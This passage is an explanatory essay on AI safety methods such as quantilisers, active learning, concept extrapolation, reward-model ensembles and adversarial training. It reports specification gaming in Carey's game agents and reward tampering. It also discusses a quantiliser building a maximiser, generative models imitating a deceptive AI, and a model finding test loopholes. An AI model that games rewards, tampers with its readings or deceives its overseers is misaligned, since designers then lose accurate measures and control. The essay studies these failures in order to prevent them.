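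Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of an action and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The actions the quantiliser keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so it must multiply each by 1/*q* to make them add up to 1. It never takes the others. For every action, therefore, *Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that the AI's goal leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then

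E_*Q*[*c*] = Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

With *q* = 0.01, the expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base behaviour. If an ordinary action has a one-in-a-million chance of being a disastrous error, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in ten thousand. This limit holds even if the designers don't know what the error would be. In the terms Taylor used for burritos, a 0.01-quantiliser has at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of unnaturalness.

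No other rule offers a better trade-off between expected score and worst-case harm if the hidden harm might fall on whichever actions the agent favours most. Suppose an agent takes some action 1,000 times as often as the base behaviour does. If all the hidden harm falls on that action, the agent's expected harm is 1,000 times the base level. An agent's worst case therefore depends on the largest factor by which it multiplies any action's probability. A 0.01-quantiliser has the highest expected score of any agent whose largest factor is 100, because it multiplies the probabilities of the top-ranked actions by 100, working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1.

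A penalty on KL divergence doesn't limit how many times more likely an answer can become. In the example of heavy-tailed errors, a model moved 0.00001 of its probability onto answers that originally had a probability of 10⁻¹². This made those answers ten million times more likely but barely changed the KL divergence. A 0.01-quantiliser could give them a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰.

A similar argument applies to an AI that might tamper with its readings. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that picks at random from the states where its observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 states have an observed reward of at least 0.9, and at most 50 of those readings are false. Even if the true reward in those 50 states is 0, the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whereas an agent that goes to the state with the highest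 reading might get 0. The argument works only if real successes far outnumber false ones, and a more capable AI might know many more ways to produce false ones.

#### Choosing how hard to search

A smaller *q* gives the AI a better expected score but a weaker guarantee. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this balance can change. A model can give three answers, which it ordinarily gives with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The scores are a fairly good guide to the two common answers, but the worst answer gets the highest score. The table shows what a quantiliser would do.

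| *q* | Chance of the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection helps because it mostly removes the mediocre answer. Below a *q* of about 0.064, the quantiliser does worse than a model that doesn't select at all, although its average score keeps rising. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises quantilisers because designers can keep lowering *q* and see apparent improvements until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

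Best-of-*n*, the method that Gao and colleagues measured, gives a similar guarantee. The chance that a particular answer appears among *n* draws is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in a single draw, so choosing the best of 100 answers multiplies any hidden expected harm by at most 100. At *n* = 60,000, the limit is too high to be much use.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines methods of this kind and finds that, as they optimise harder, true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. Where quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the "hacking threshold" and proposes hedging by keeping the choice closer to the model's ordinary answers. Locating the threshold requires measuring true quality, however, so designers still need human judgement to choose the setting.

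#### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers a single choice. If an AI quantilises ten decisions in a row with *q* = 0.5, a particular sequence can become 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely as under the base behaviour. With *q* = 0.01, three decisions are enough for a factor of a million, which could turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a certainty. The AI could keep the factor at 1/*q* by choosing one plan at the start that covers every situation, but long plans are much harder to sample and rank.

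*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of a series of choices. It replaces the unknown cost of a whole plan with an unknown penalty in the reward function. An algorithm can then find the best policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. The method assumes that the costs are independent. This may not hold for a trading AI if no single trade does noticeable harm but thousands in the same direction would crash the market.

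An AI might also escape its limit by building another AI. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a maximiser, because the maximiser would probably achieve one. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser would avoid this if handing decisions to a maximiser were very unusual in the base distribution. But building powerful AI is ordinary if the base distribution describes what AI engineers do. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to make its successors quantilisers too.

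#### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantiliser can't be much safer than the behaviour it starts from. If ordinary actions cause a disaster 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantiliser could cause one every time without breaking the guarantee. The base distribution also has to contain good actions. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure cancer, *q* has to be around one in a billion for the AI to find such a plan reliably, and the limit on expected harm rises to a billion times the base level. Taylor and colleagues consider the main problem to be finding a distribution that is safe to sample from at random but whose top 1% will probably solve the task.

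A very accurate model of a person could cause the opposite difficulty. If it predicts with near certainty what the person will do, the quantiliser has practically only one ordinary action to choose from. One suggestion is to vary the simulated person's starting thoughts, since people would carry out many more plans if they happened to think of them.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes sampling from a generative model, such as a language model, on the condition that the result is good. The post expresses doubt that this makes such models much safer. If someone asks for work far better than any person has done, the model may most naturally continue by imitating a superhuman AI, which could be deceptive.

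The proof does not refer to human values, but a base distribution taken from people reflects them. For example, people avoid poisonous ingredients for reasons that may not appear in the AI's goal. A quantiliser that starts from their cooking therefore inherits some of that caution, while one that starts from random movements of a robot arm inherits none.

#### Tests in three games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds and how well the method works in practice. It divides the true value of an action into the score the AI knows and a hidden part. If the hidden part can subtract unlimited value but add only a limited amount, quantilising gives the best guarantee. If it can subtract only a limited amount, the AI gets the best guarantee from either maximising the known score or imitating people. If it can add or subtract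 unlimited value, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a quantiliser might discard the rare actions that do enormous good.

Carey then gave agents misleading scores in three simulated games. One agent was supposed to drive a car out of a valley but got points for being further to the right, and it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. A hopping robot got points for leaning forward, so it leaned until it fell over. In video pinball, Carey used the game's own score but wanted to prevent the trick of trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

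Carey trained quantilisers to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human games, using 901 recorded games for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. In all three, they achieved better true results than agents that maximised the score. Compared with agents that imitated all the human games, the quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better with the robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse with the car and in pinball, even though pinball was the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. He points out that the agents had only a sample of human play and copied it imperfectly. The games were simple and each agent had only five runs, so this is modest evidence that limited search avoids the worst results, and weaker evidence that it achieves much more than imitation.

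### Asking the question that divides the hypotheses

A quantiliser has no more information about the intended category than a maximiser does. Active learning is a way to seek that missing information. The learner keeps every hypothesis about the category that fits its data and asks a person about the case that will best separate them. Ideally, half the hypotheses include the case and half exclude it, so either answer removes half of them. At that rate, a learner that starts with *M* hypotheses needs about log₂ *M* questions, or 20 for a million hypotheses.

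Suppose an AI for doctors has four hypotheses about its goal: more cancer, less cancer, more years of healthy life, or fewer. It asks whether removing a tumour is good. A "yes" leaves "less cancer" and "more years of healthy life". It then asks whether killing everyone is good, since this would eliminate cancer. A "no" leaves only "more years of healthy life". In the tank story, an active learner could have asked how to label a photograph of a tank in sunshine, and the answer would have ruled out the hypothesis that the labels referred to the weather.

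The process still works when people sometimes answer wrongly, but it takes more questions. If 10% of answers are wrong, each answer carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1, so identifying one of a million hypotheses takes at least 38 questions on average.

Each answer brings human values back in, because the learner relies on a person to say which hypothesis matters, even if it found all of them by clustering. The person also has to understand the question, and an AI's internal model of a plan may have no simple translation into words. Some faults are also easier to commit than to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that an AI writing a story could plagiarise more easily than a reader could notice. They discuss Christiano's suggestion that the AI accompany each action with a report, such as a list of works that the story copies, but nobody knows what kind of report would reveal every possible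 fault.

#### When each answer removes only one hypothesis

Questions cannot halve the set of hypotheses if each hypothesis differs from a shared rule on only one case. In the tennis example, which has 24 kinds of day, suppose that one hypothesis is a simple rule about good days. Another 24 hypotheses agree with the rule except on one kind of day, which is different for each. If the simple rule is correct, asking about a windy, rainy day rules out only the hypothesis that makes an exception for that day. The learner has to ask about all 24 kinds, although five questions would be enough if each one halved the remaining hypotheses, since log₂ 25 is less than 5.

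This will happen whenever the hypotheses include every computer program, because a program can always make an exception for one case. A preference for short programs may help. Specifying one arbitrary image among the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ in *Magical Categories* can take 65,536 bits, so a learner with that preference would give nearly all such exceptions negligible probability. But some important exceptions are short. "Food is safe unless it contains ricin" is barely longer than "food is safe", so the learner may have to ask about each poison separately.

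A stricter method, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, classifies a case only when all plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise asks. A KWIK learner would ask about the cryonically suspended brain as long as one plausible hypothesis classified it as a person. It would also ask about Terri Schiavo, but people would give different answers.

Under the right conditions, a KWIK learner makes no critical errors and asks only a limited number of questions. But each answer may rule out only one hypothesis, so a million hypotheses could require 999,999 questions. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that efficient methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. In the medical example, none of the four hypotheses includes consent, so the AI could finish its questions and then confidently recommend forced treatment.

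### Learning several categories from the same labels

An AI that has learned a single category may not know which other category to ask about. Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation is meant to produce the alternatives. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes "model splintering", which happens when the features that people used to define a goal no longer apply. His example from physics is the ether, a substance that scientists once thought carried light. When they abandoned it, they found a new framework and extended their old results into it instead of discarding them all. Armstrong wants an AI to be able to do the same with its goals, which would address Byrnes's worry about applying a fixed concept to new situations.

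Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, created the HappyFaces benchmark to test a small part of this. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has the word "SAD", so the labels fit both a classifier that reads expressions and one that reads words. The system also gets unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It must learn both classifiers without being told which pictures are mixed. A person could then say which classifier they wanted by answering a question about a mixed picture.

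The developers tested both classifiers on equal numbers of all four combinations and averaged their accuracy. A system that relied on the words for both tasks would score 75%, because it would always be right about the words and right half the time about the expressions. When Aligned AI released the benchmark, its best method scored 92.5% when mixed pictures made up 10% of the unlabelled data, and averaged 90.3% as that share varied from 0 to 30%.

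Aligned AI compared its method with an existing one, DivDis, which trains classifiers to fit the same labels while making their answers on the unlabelled pictures as unrelated as possible. DivDis works best when about half of these pictures are mixed, because the expression then doesn't help predict the word. When 10% are mixed, the two correct classifiers agree 90% of the time, so forcing the answers to be unrelated pushes the classifiers away from the right features.

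One commenter suggested a simpler approach that begins with clustering. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, use the labels to identify the two unmixed ones, and then pair each with a mixed group in the two possible ways. The unlabelled data would then supply the candidate categories, and people would need to provide only enough information to choose between them.

Two classifiers don't cover all the possibilities, though. "Happy" might mean that the face is smiling, that the word is "HAPPY", that at least one of these is true, or that both are. All four rules fit the labels. If a person says a smiling face marked "SAD" is happy, both "the face is smiling" and "at least one is true" remain possible, so the system has to ask a second question. Five features that always coincide in training have 32 combinations, and the labels cover only two. That leaves 2³⁰, or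 about a billion, possible rules, and the system would have to ask 30 questions to choose between them.

Aligned AI also applied concept extrapolation to an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the coin is elsewhere, ordinary agents usually run to the right and pick it up only by accident. Aligned AI's system, ACE, compares new levels with its training levels and generates a second possible goal. Fortune (2023) reported that ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in different places before it selected getting the coin as its goal.

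Those levels gave the agent no information about rewards, so they could show that the two goals differed but not which one the designers wanted. A person, or a preference built into the algorithm, still had to choose between them. Both tests also included cases where the features did not occur together, whereas ancient Greece had no cases like Schiavo's. To prepare for such a case, an AI would have to predict it and ask about it before acting, which is much harder than sorting pictures it already has.

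### Combining several reward models

Developers can also use disagreement between reward models as a warning. They train an ensemble of reward models that start from different random numbers or learn from different samples of comparisons. They score each answer by its lowest rating, or by its average rating minus a penalty for disagreement. A language model that optimises this score gains little from an answer that exploits a flaw in only one reward model.

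In the example with three answers, 0.40 of the worst answer's 0.64 score came from an irrelevant feature. A second reward model that ignored the feature would rate that answer only 0.24. If both models rated the best answer 0.62, it would win under the lowest-rating rule.

The benefit of using several reward models depends on how independent their errors are. If five models each wrongly accept one bad answer in 100, and their errors are unrelated, all five will accept only one in ten billion. But if a tenth of each model's errors are common to all of them, the ensemble accepts at least one bad answer in 1,000, and adding more models of the same kind won't lower that rate. A search through a billion bad answers could then find a million that every model accepts. Models trained on the same human comparisons will also tend to copy the same mistakes from them.

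An ensemble adds no information about human values beyond what the comparisons contain, unless its disagreements prompt someone to ask a person. Without comparisons, agreement among its members is even weaker evidence, because separate systems can learn the same wrong category.

### Training on the cases that fool the classifier

Adversarial training searches for the classifier's errors before the AI can exploit them. An attacker, usually another program, looks for a case that the classifier gets wrong. Developers label the case correctly, retrain the classifier and let the attacker try again. This can reveal errors that random tests would almost never find, like those in the two-spheres experiment. Adversarial training also improved the image classifiers that Davis described.

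Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that adversarial training was not yet a solution, because people have to label strange examples that they may find hard to judge, and because networks trained on many such examples were still fooled by others. Labelling takes effort and also brings human judgements about values into the category. Adversarial training can therefore correct a boundary that depends on human values, but only as well as people can judge the cases the attacker finds.

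The number of rounds can also be very large, because correcting one error may leave many like it, as with the poisoned burritos. If 1,000 poisons each need their own correction, developers need at least 1,000 successful attacks. They need far fewer if the classifier learns from the first dozen to reject anything toxic. The number of rounds therefore depends heavily on which natural categories the network has already learned.

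The attacker has to be strong enough to find the flaws the finished AI would find. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, which roughly tend to appear in order as optimisation increases. The last is adversarial Goodhart, in which an intelligent agent deliberately manipulates the measure. A classifier that survives weak attacks may therefore fail in a new way against a stronger one. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found loopholes that the test designers had missed. Developers can fix such loopholes once a model has exposed them, but the only attacker as strong as their most capable model may be another copy of it.
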